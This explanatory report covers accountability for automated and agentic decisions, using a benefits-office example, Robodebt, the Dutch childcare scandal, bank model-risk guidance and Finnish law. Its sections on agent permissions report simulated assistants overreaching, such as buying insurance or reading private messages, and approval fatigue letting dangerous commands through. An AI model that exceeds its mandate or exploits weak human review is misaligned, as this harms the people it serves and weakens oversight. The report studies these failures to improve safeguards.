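Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break up an objective and pursue its own sub-goals. They would set the agent's level of autonomy based on factors such as the task's importance, its reversibility and how easily someone can verify the result. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would get access only when needed and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If monitoring detected suspicious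 behaviour, the system would cancel permissions along the whole delegation chain.

They would also delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely, and would otherwise split the task into smaller parts. "Correct the cook's claim" is hard to check at a glance, but "list the gross pay on these three payslips" is easy. Splitting helps less with judgements such as whether two people who share a flat live as a couple, because someone still has to weigh the answers together.

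This framework is also a design, and the paper reports no tests of it. Some of its aims conflict. For example, it would make human reviewers slow down and give reasons when a case is uncertain, but the paper also warns that too many requests will make them approve without thinking.

### Checking authority when the money moves

An agent can lose its authority after it decides to make a payment but before the payment is made. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, November 2026) begins with a payment that passes every check before the bank withdraws the agent's mandate. A system that relied on the earlier result would still send the money. The paper's model repeats every check when the bank books the payment.

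In this model, a person's approval covers one specific act under one mandate, policy, system configuration and state of the evidence. If a caseworker approves €400 for the cleaner on Monday, and on Tuesday another payslip arrives or the office updates the agent, the approval no longer counts and the caseworker has to review the case again.

The system checks the limits, books the payment and writes the record in a single step, so no other payment can use the same money between the check and the booking. In one example, two payments of 40 units would each fit within a cap of 70 alone, but together they exceed it, so only one can go through. The model also checks that the bank could cover the possible losses from the new payment and the payments it has already made.

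The mandate assigns each act to one of three modes. In automatic mode the agent proceeds alone, and in approval mode it waits for a person. In monitoring mode it proceeds unless a person stops it, which counts as control only if that person has the power, the information and enough time to do so. Detecting a problem, notifying someone, assessing it and stopping the payment must all happen before the payment is committed. If the office's payments went out 30 minutes after the agent proposed them, caseworkers who need 40 minutes per claim could not review them in time to stop them.

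Kurz and colleagues also distinguish following an instruction from following the mandate. If the director wants fast answers for claimants but somebody configures the agent to save staff time, the agent can follow its settings exactly and still breach the mandate. A reviewer would need to see both the rule the director authorised and the rule the agent applied.

Kurz and colleagues tested their model only in simulations with invented rules and payments. Of 144 payment histories, 123 should have ended with the payment blocked. A version that reused earlier information released 23 of them, while the versions that checked again made no mistakes. These tests show that the code follows its rules, but they involved no real bank and no language model that might misread a document. Kurz and colleagues also collected 15 survey responses, which helped them decide how to handle blocked payments, such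 as by giving each one a responsible person and a deadline. A missed deadline sends the case to someone else but never releases the money.

### When the written authority is wrong

A precise mandate can still name the wrong person. The office's agent, like the one that pre-approved discounts, has information only about the written roles. It may follow its mandate and send difficult claims to the duty supervisor, even though every caseworker knows that the supervisor approves anything and that a senior clerk understands the rules on seasonal work.

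*The Authority Resolution Framework*, published in August 2026, proposes a score, the "DNA-Coefficient", to measure the gap between written and actual authority. An organisation would estimate it by comparing past decisions with the official rules, mapping whom people consult, and interviewing staff. Business, technical and governance teams would each have to confirm the score. Nobody has validated the method yet, and even with a reliable score, the office would still have to decide what to change. The director could give the clerk formal authority, but the informal arrangement may be one that the rules were meant to prevent.

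### What people approve when agents ask

A mandate that sends exceptions to a person works only if that person reviews them carefully. The general evidence suggests that such review is often a formality, and agents make the problem worse because they can ask for approval dozens of times an hour. People then develop approval fatigue and agree to requests without reading them.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Approving so many could be sensible if nearly all the requests are safe, so the company also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89%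 of the same commands, however long the session.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automatic check works. In August 2026 the company began making that check the default on several plans. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

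OpenAI offers a similar arrangement, in which a second agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The second agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code hidden in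 the script to run.

Experienced users seem to move from approving each of an agent's actions to monitoring the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40% and also interrupt the agent more often. This shift is reasonable for code that users can restore, but less so for payments.

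An alternative is to let users set rules in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

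| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. In the initial sample of 94 randomly assigned people, the rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less than step-by-step approval (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 of those people were in the rules group, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. In the full sample of 113, the adjusted difference was 20.1 points. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

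The rules failed mostly because they left decisions to be made later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because someone approved them at the time. Choosing "never" for private data would have blocked two overreaching actions without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

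The experiment does not explain why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions, but the people who saw each request had also chosen to be asked, so they may have differed from the others. Overreach was not always unwanted. Under step-by-step approval, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport, though nobody had asked it to. The assistant was imaginary and spent no real money, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

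Even so, people in the step-by-step group caught a larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that people tend to miss what they rarely see. Seven of the 18 requests the group saw were overreach, while each tester saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. An office whose agent usually behaves well is closer to the testers' situation.

Current products offer few good alternatives to constant permission requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that users often have to choose between these requests and an AI reviewer over which they have little or no control. An "always allow" button reduces the requests but silently widens what the agent may do, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Sandboxing avoids this widening and cut Claude Code's requests by 84%,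 but it protects users only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Some tools learn from past approvals, but *Let the Agent Do It?* found that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than trust.

The benefits office would therefore do better to settle as much as it can in the mandate. A ban on refusing claims works even when caseworkers are tired, provided that the agent's account cannot issue refusals. For the remaining cases, caseworkers could review one plan per claim, since Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Users may reject plans because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger, so the office would still have to test whether its reviewers spot dangers. A useful request would show the caseworker how much the agent proposes to pay the cleaner, which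 payslips it used, and whether the office could get the money back.

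## What tests of accuracy, bias and explainability leave out

Once an office has decided what its software may do, it needs to know whether the software does it well. The usual tests of the model check how often it is right, whether it treats groups differently, and which inputs led to its output. These tests are useful, but a system can pass all three and still take money from people who owe nothing.

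### What each test establishes

An accuracy test compares a system's outputs with recorded outcomes. At the error rates used earlier for routing, the benefits office's software drafts 160 wrong awards and 400 wrong refusals a month, so it is right on 94.4% of the 10,000 claims. The office doesn't know that figure, because its records count a draft as correct unless somebody later corrects it. The cleaner's refusal, for example, counts as correct unless she appeals. If caseworkers and the appeal body correct 300 of the 560 mistakes, the other 260 count as correct and measured accuracy is 97%.

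The result also depends on the target, which is what the model was trained to predict. Suppose the supplier trained it to predict which claims caseworkers had refused in the past. If caseworkers had routinely refused seasonal workers who qualified, the model would learn to do the same, and the test would count those refusals as correct.

A bias test compares selection rates or error rates between groups. Suppose half the claims come from women:

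| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Draft refusals | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| People who qualify | 4,200 | 4,040 |
| People who qualify but get a draft refusal | 280 (6.7%) | 120 (3.0%) |

The software passes a test of selection rates but fails a test of error rates, so the result depends on which test the office ran. If the supplier equalized the error rates, so that the software wrongly refused 4.9% of each group, it would pass both tests, but about 400 people a month would still be wrongly refused. A rule that is unlawful for everyone may produce no difference between groups for these tests to detect.

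An explanation shows which inputs most affected an output. One common kind starts from the average score and adds or subtracts an amount for each input. The cleaner's might start at 45, add 31 for recorded earnings and 2 for household size, and subtract 4 for rent, which gives 74. This describes the model accurately and points to the input that is out of date. But she can't tell from it which months the record covers, who chose them, or whether the law allows the office to use them.

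Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes understanding a decision from being able to contest it. Knowing that their risk score was 0.73 does not enable someone to check the score or test it with different facts. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11, and people with at least some access won 101 of 109. Stewart attributes much of that gap to selection, so it does not show that access causes people to win. Stewart proposes a right to rerun the system with changed inputs. For example, a cleaner who was refused an award could enter last month's wages and see whether the decision changed.

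Some faults appear after the tests or have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the director lowers the threshold from 70 to 60 to save money, and 700 claims a month score between 60 and 69. If 620 of those claimants qualify, the software drafts 620 more wrongful refusals a month, although the model's scores haven't changed since the office tested it. The test results would also be the same whether caseworkers overturned 300 drafts a month or none. And if the cleaner wins her appeal after four months, the office will record a corrected mistake, even if she has lost her flat in the meantime.

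### Robodebt: correct arithmetic and an unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm without using a learned model. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how it came about. The overview chapter of the commission's report, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

The Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, it told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then calculated a debt as if the person had earned the average every fortnight.

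Someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, declaring everything correctly. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which this person earned nothing. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight for someone with no income and zero for someone earning A$1,000, this person would face a demand for A$6,500, and possibly a 10% penalty of A$650, despite owing nothing.

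Robodebt's income averaging was arithmetically correct, but the law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Averaging assumes steady earnings. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have them, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

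Employees of the department devised the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at another department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the version for Cabinet stated that no new law was needed. Cabinet approved this version, which left out averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

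The same proposal removed most of the human checks. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They looked through each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, and its predicted savings depended on keeping staff out. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

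Many people were never likely to reply. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact, yet the department went ahead with the full system in September 2016. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed online, had debts based on averaging. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister in December 2016 explaining why the debts were wrong. Members of the appeals tribunal also set debts aside because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department did not appeal. It recalculated those debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, and few other people could learn of them because the tribunal did not publish such decisions.

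The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

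An accuracy test that checks a system against its own data produces findings like the Ombudsman's. Better testing would have caught the software's ordinary bugs, such as counting one employer's wages twice, but a bug-free version would still have billed the person with A$26,000. Comparing a sample of debts with real payslips would have quickly exposed the averaging, and so would a plain explanation of each debt, which the notices never gave. But neither would have given anyone the power to stop the scheme, and officials who had already set aside legal advice might have set aside a test report too.

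The Commission therefore recommends measures beyond testing, including a clear route to review, publication of the business rules so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendations or agreed with them in principle, but promised only to consider the audit body.

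### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a risk model and officials both contributed to the harm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the tax authorities adopted in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications for their risk of being inaccurate. The model adjusted itself as it processed cases. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores.

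When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended the family's payments and an official investigated. The official could not see what had produced the risk score, but could label the parents as fraudsters however small their error. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received. If alleged fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities presumed they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, so they had a reason to pursue families whether or not the accusation was right.

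Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax service €2.7 million for keeping records of people's second nationality and using them to decide whom to investigate (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

Model tests would have found more in the Dutch case than in Australia. Comparing risk scores by nationality should have revealed the difference, and an explanation of a single score could have shown an official that citizenship had raised it. But a model that didn't use citizenship would still have sent families to officials who reclaimed a year's benefit over a missing signature. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry put the blame more widely, on a government "blind to the consequences of policies and decision-making"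 (DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)).

### Faults that begin outside the model

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, criticise research on accountability for concentrating on models. They argue that problems often begin in a system's purpose, in mistaken assumptions about its use, or in how people organise the work around it. Even a clear explanation of the model cannot reveal these problems. Different people also need different information. An engineer may want to know how much weight the model gives to earnings, while a court needs to know who decided to use three months of earnings and under what authority.

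They also object that explanations leave the work of challenging a decision to the person affected. The cleaner would have to understand a scoring model, find the fault and argue about it, even though she had no choice about being scored. They suggest that most people care more about what a decision process is for and what it does to them than about how a model works.

Third, Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system never think to record how they made their choices. This is a separate problem from companies hiding information to protect trade secrets, and from models that are hard for anyone to follow. Attention to the model can make unwitting opacity worse. The benefits office might keep every version of its model but have no note of why the data team chose the tax record.

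Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on law and earlier research, and do not count how often faults begin outside the model. The Australian and Dutch cases fit their argument, but both are famous failures and may not be typical. Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations and other tests of the model are useful, and propose keeping records of the whole process as well.

### When an accurate prediction does not justify a decision

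A more radical objection is that even an accurate model may be a poor basis for decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Examples include tools that predict rearrest, job performance or dropping out of university.

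Suppose the benefits office has one place left on a training course. One claimant has an 80% chance of still being out of work in a year, which the course would lower to 78%. Another has a 50% chance, which it would lower to 25%. If the office used an accurate model to pick the claimant most likely to stay unemployed, it would choose the first, though the course would help the second far more. The office needs to know how much the course would lower each claimant's risk, and records of who stayed unemployed don't contain that.

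Predictions can also mislead in the opposite direction. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. This matched the data because those patients were more likely to go to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

Supporters of prediction reply that some decisions need only a prediction. Whether to carry an umbrella, for example, depends only on whether it will rain, since the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no such decision among the real policy problems they analysed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that all four critics wrote with many others, treats the gap between predicting and intervening as a research problem.

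The gap is one of seven flaws on their list. Another is the choice of target. ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients for a high-risk health programme, predicted the cost of their care as a stand-in for how ill they were, but people with poor access to care cost less than their illness would suggest. The others are training data that don't match the people being judged, limits to how well anyone can predict people's lives, unequal performance between groups, a lack of ways to contest decisions, and people changing their behaviour to suit the model. Letting people contest decisions weakens the business case in particular, because explaining decisions and hearing appeals takes up the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

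Wang and colleagues checked eight widely used systems for all seven flaws and found at least some evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until the people deploying them show otherwise, though they would ask less of a travel agency choosing whom to send offers than of a court.

The evidence for the presumption is partial or circumstantial in more than half of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose the systems for the importance of their decisions, so the results may not hold for every predictive tool. Their definition excludes software that applies hand-written rules, as Robodebt did, and models that imitate past human decisions. If the benefits office trained its model on caseworkers' old refusals, the argument would not directly apply to it.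 However, Wang and colleagues do not suggest that falling outside their definition makes a system legitimate.

### What only a model test can find

Model tests are still necessary, because a review of the process can't show whether a model is inaccurate or biased unless somebody tests it. The company Epic sold American hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An outside study in 2021 measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Even a hospital with a clear purpose for the tool, trained doctors and complete records could not have known that the tool was less accurate than claimed without comparing its scores with which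 patients developed sepsis.

Bias can be just as hard to see in single cases. Each of the 280 wrongful refusals of women might look like an ordinary mistake to the caseworker who opened the file, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts them. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is sceptical about how much such counting achieves, but lists cases in which it led to changes. For instance, Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding that it was biased by gender.

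Narayanan's main complaint about hiring software is that vendors advertise bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. In one of the few independent checks, journalists found that a video-interview tool scored the same candidate much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. The finding is a good argument against testing for bias alone, but it also supports testing models more thoroughly, since it took a model test to expose the problem.

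Model tests are also quick to repeat. The benefits office would need about 133 hours to check 200 closed claims against payslips, at 40 minutes each. It could then test each new version of the model, or a rival supplier's model, on the same claims in minutes and compare the results, until claims changed enough to make the sample out of date. Reviews of a process are harder to compare, because two competent reviewers may interview different people and disagree about what matters.

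The sample would also catch mistakes like the cleaner's if it included people whose hours had recently changed. Poor reference data therefore explains some of what accuracy tests leave out. But even the best test of the model would not detect a lowered threshold, a caseworker who signs everything, or a late appeal.

### What banks already check

Banks have combined the two kinds of check for years. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026.

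Under the new guidance, development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. A sound, accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank misuses it, so using it for a new purpose calls for further analysis. If the benefits office followed this advice, it could not use a model bought for sorting claims to pick people for fraud investigations without further analysis. The guidance also covers comparing outputs with real outcomes, monitoring the model in use, keeping an inventory of models, naming who is responsible for each activity, and validating products from vendors who won't reveal their code.

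Its most useful idea for other organisations is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. The lawyers who questioned averaging in 2014 had the expertise but not the standing, and the proposal went to Cabinet without their advice.

The guidance would not have covered Robodebt, even if a bank had run it. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and Robodebt divided a year's pay by 26. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, though the agencies still expect banks to work out suitable controls for whatever it leaves out. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.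 The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it.

The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as losses and errors in a bank's accounts. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan misses out on some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. The guidance includes no procedure for applicants to appeal. A benefits office that adopted it unchanged would look hardest for wrong awards, which cost it money, and would have little reason to look for people like the cleaner.

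## Recording and approving a decision process

If the cleaner appeals, the appeal body will want to know who chose to use three months of earnings, which threshold applied that day, and whether the caseworker opened her file. Testing the model afterwards can't recover these facts, so somebody has to record them when the decision is made. Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable when its records let other people examine individual decisions and the process as a whole.

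### An idea from judicial review

The idea comes from English administrative law, which has long dealt with officials whose thinking nobody can observe. In judicial review, a court usually examines how an official reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was the best one. It checks whether the right person decided, considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and got the facts right. English law has no general duty to give reasons, so courts can often review a decision without a full explanation of it.

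A court could review software in the same way, checking whether the office considered the relevant facts about the cleaner by looking at which inputs the designers chose and which data went into her score. The court would not need to understand how the model combines its inputs to establish that the office ignored her payslips. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this approach but not the legal standards, so a company could keep reviewable records without taking on the duties of a public body.

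A court, a regulator and a claimant need different information, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend that an organisation work out who is likely to demand an account of each step, and from whom, before it decides what to record.

### What to record, stage by stage

Their framework divides the process into four stages and twelve steps. Applied to the benefits office, it gives:

| Stage and steps | What the office records | Who needs it | Question it answers |
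|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning: problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The purpose, the procedure the software replaces, the expected harms, the supplier's contract | The ministry, auditors, courts | Why does the office use this system, and may it? |
| Model building: data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from, which options the team rejected, test results, managers' approvals | Regulators, outside experts, later developers | Why three months of earnings? |
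| Decision-making: deployment, use, consequences | Staff training, inputs and outputs, what the caseworker saw and did, letters and payments | The claimant, the appeal body, the quality team | How did the office reach this refusal, and what followed? |
| Investigation: audit, disclosure | Who checked what, what they found and fixed, what the office handed over and to whom | Regulators, parliament, the director | Did anyone look for faults and correct them? |

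Managers have the most to account for at the commissioning stage. A supplier can refuse to help unless its contract requires it to. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy because the system belonged to another company. The benefits office would need a clause that lets it audit its supplier or demand information.

Researchers have designed standard forms for documenting model building. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, and a model card describes a model's intended use and test results. Rejected options are more likely to go unrecorded. For example, the data team may have considered asking each claimant for their latest payslip, but dropped the idea because someone would have to type in the figures. A two-line note of that discussion would explain the cleaner's refusal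 better than an accuracy figure would.

Once the system is in use, the office has to record what people actually do, since daily practice tends to drift from the manual. The manual may require caseworkers to examine every draft refusal, but the office would find the 500 that nobody reads only if it recorded which files caseworkers opened.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can hide what matters. If the software writes 300 log entries for each claim, the office collects three million a month, while the reason for using three months of earnings may be in the minutes of one meeting. An organisation can overwhelm a reader this way deliberately or through carelessness. Gaps in the records can also mislead. If the office logged every calculation but nothing that its staff did, an investigator would probably blame the model. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are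 accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person asking for them.

They offer a way to think about records but do not test it in a working organisation. They also accept that records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them. For example, officials had legal doubts about Robodebt on file before the scheme began.

### How Finland came to approve procedures

Finland came to require many of these records by law after its agencies had automated decisions for years without a general law that allowed it. In 2018, after taxpayers complained about incorrect tax decisions, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman asked for an explanation. According to Hirvonen (2022), the ombudsman found that no suitably precise law supported the fully automated procedure, and questioned who was accountable for its decisions.

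In the same period the government sent parliament four bills to permit automated decisions in particular fields, such as immigration and patient insurance. The Constitutional Law Committee objected that the bills did not define precisely enough which decisions software could make. In 2019 the committee told ministries to stop proposing rules field by field and to consider a general law, according to the government's subsequent bill (Regeringen 2022).

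Parliament passed that bill as a set of amendments. The two most relevant here, both published in Suomen säädöskokoelma, the official statute book, took effect on 1 May 2023. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023) amends the Administrative Procedure Act and determines what an authority may automate. *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) amends the Information Management Act and determines how the authority must approve, record and monitor the procedure.

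Software may decide a matter alone only if no part of it needs case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. In the cleaner's case, a caseworker could decide which weeks count as her current earnings, and the software could then calculate the award and issue it. The software must follow "processing rules" that a person has written in advance, so a model that learned its own rules from past claims would not qualify.

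The claimant must be able to ask the authority for a free review, which in general a person must carry out. The authority need not offer this review if the software grants what the claimant asked for and the decision affects nobody else. In each decision, the authority must state that software made it and where to find the document that approved the procedure.

### From documentation to deployment decision

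Before a decision process is approved, the authority writes down its processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. This record includes how the authority prevents discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the person and gives reasons. A named approver checks that the content is lawful and dates the record. Under a law requiring these steps, a named official at the Australian agency would have had to approve Robodebt's income averaging.

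The authority must verify that the procedure matches the documentation before using it, and again whenever it makes changes. It must also use suitable technical measures, based on a risk assessment, to keep the data accurate and up to date. That duty would at least have raised the question of whether a three-month earnings record is current enough for someone whose hours have just changed.

The authority then makes a deployment decision, the official decision that puts the procedure into use. It covers the whole procedure, including the points where a person takes over, so approving the software alone is not enough. The deployment decision must contain at least:

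- the reasons, including the legal conditions for automation and the provisions applied
- a list of the documents behind it
- the date of the decision and the planned start date
- the decision-maker
- a contact point for questions

The authority publishes the decision on its website. It needs a new decision if it later makes a change that reopens the question of whether the legal conditions are met. Changing the way a letter looks would presumably not require one, but using one month of earnings instead of three probably would.

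Once the procedure is in use, the authority monitors the results. If it finds an error that could affect outcomes, it must act without delay and record the error, its effects and the correction. For at least five years after each decision, it must be able to show which processing rules decided the matter and at which stages a person took part. It must keep the rules and the deployment decision for at least five years after it retires the procedure, counting from the start of the next calendar year. If an office retired its procedure in March 2027, it would have to keep them until at least the end of 2032.

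These rules also determine who is responsible for a decision that no official made. Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the legality of what they do, which is difficult to apply when no official handles the case. The law therefore assigns that responsibility to the people who work on the software. The authority must record who does what, and name who is responsible for checking quality before use and who is responsible for quality and errors afterwards. Public employees who are not civil servants face the same criminal liability for these tasks as civil servants do, except that a court cannot remove them from office. In return, the authority need not name a contact person in a decision made by software, and gives the claimant a web address instead.

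### One published decision

KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) is a typical deployment decision. KEHA is a government agency that runs the online system of Finland's employment services. On 14 October 2024 it approved a procedure for issuing employment statements at the start and end of a job search. The bodies that pay unemployment benefit use these statements to decide whether to pay.

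KEHA begins with the legal basis. It explains that software will decide cases where the law and the facts give one clear answer, and cases where the law leaves room for interpretation but officials have always decided that type of case the same way. The software uses only fixed rules, not probabilistic reasoning.

Other rules determine which cases go to an official instead of staying automated. The software can select a case if what the jobseeker declared conflicts with other information, or as part of a wider analysis of risks. An official also reads any statement that jobseekers volunteer when KEHA asks for their views. Either rule could have helped the cleaner, since her declared earnings would not have matched the tax record and she might well have written that her employer had just halved her hours.

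A jobseeker cannot appeal against the statement, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it or appeal against the later decision on payment. Nobody can appeal against the deployment decision either. KEHA's deployment decision ends with the names of the head of unit who presented it and the department director who approved it.

A jobseeker who followed the link would learn who was responsible and how to object, but not much about the rules. KEHA lists the processing rules, the quality assurance documents and the plans for handling errors without reproducing them. It describes the procedure as thoroughly tested, but doesn't say how many test cases or mistakes there were. The English version also doesn't give a planned start date or contact point, though the law requires both.

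Other agencies publish different amounts of detail. The Legal Register Centre's *Decisions on the use of automation* lists conditions under which software will decide a request for more time to pay. For example, the applicant must have kept to earlier payment decisions and sent only one application that day. Applicants can check most of these conditions themselves.

A newer decision by the State Treasury (Statskontoret), *Införande av automatiserat beslutsförfarande vid skadeersättningar som grundar sig på statens skadeståndsansvar* (2026), covers compensation for people who lose money through mistakes by their public guardian, an official who manages their finances. A typical loss is the collection fee on a bill the guardian forgot to pay. Since 15 June 2026, software has been able to approve simple claims of this kind, but it may not reject any. The Swedish text gives the start date and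 a contact address but not the name of the person who made the decision.

Approving claims can do harm in this scheme, because the software handles only claims that guardians submit for the people they represent. If a guardian asks for too little, the software will grant too little, and the law requires no free review because the claim succeeded in full. The represented person can still sue the state in a district court.

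### Criticism and reform

The Finnish safeguards apply only when no person checks and approves the result. PRH, the patent and registration office, says that a decision is not automated when its system drafts it and an official verifies and finalises it. The benefits office could describe its procedure in the same words. But a caseworker who signs an unopened file has approved the refusal without checking it, so the safeguards arguably apply to the cleaner's claim. To recognise this, an outsider would need to know that nobody had opened her file.

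Accepting established practice in place of a clear rule carries a different risk. If caseworkers had always averaged three months of earnings, that could qualify as settled practice, and the office could program it. The approver would then have to notice that the practice, though consistent, was unfair to people whose earnings had just changed.

Researchers at the University of Helsinki argue that digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers and overlooks the perspective of ordinary citizens (India Education Diary, *University of Helsinki*). The 2023 law partly fits that description. An authority must monitor its own results, but a person who receives a wrong decision still has to spot the error and ask for a review. Since nobody can appeal against a deployment decision, 500 people with the same complaint would each have to challenge their refusal separately.

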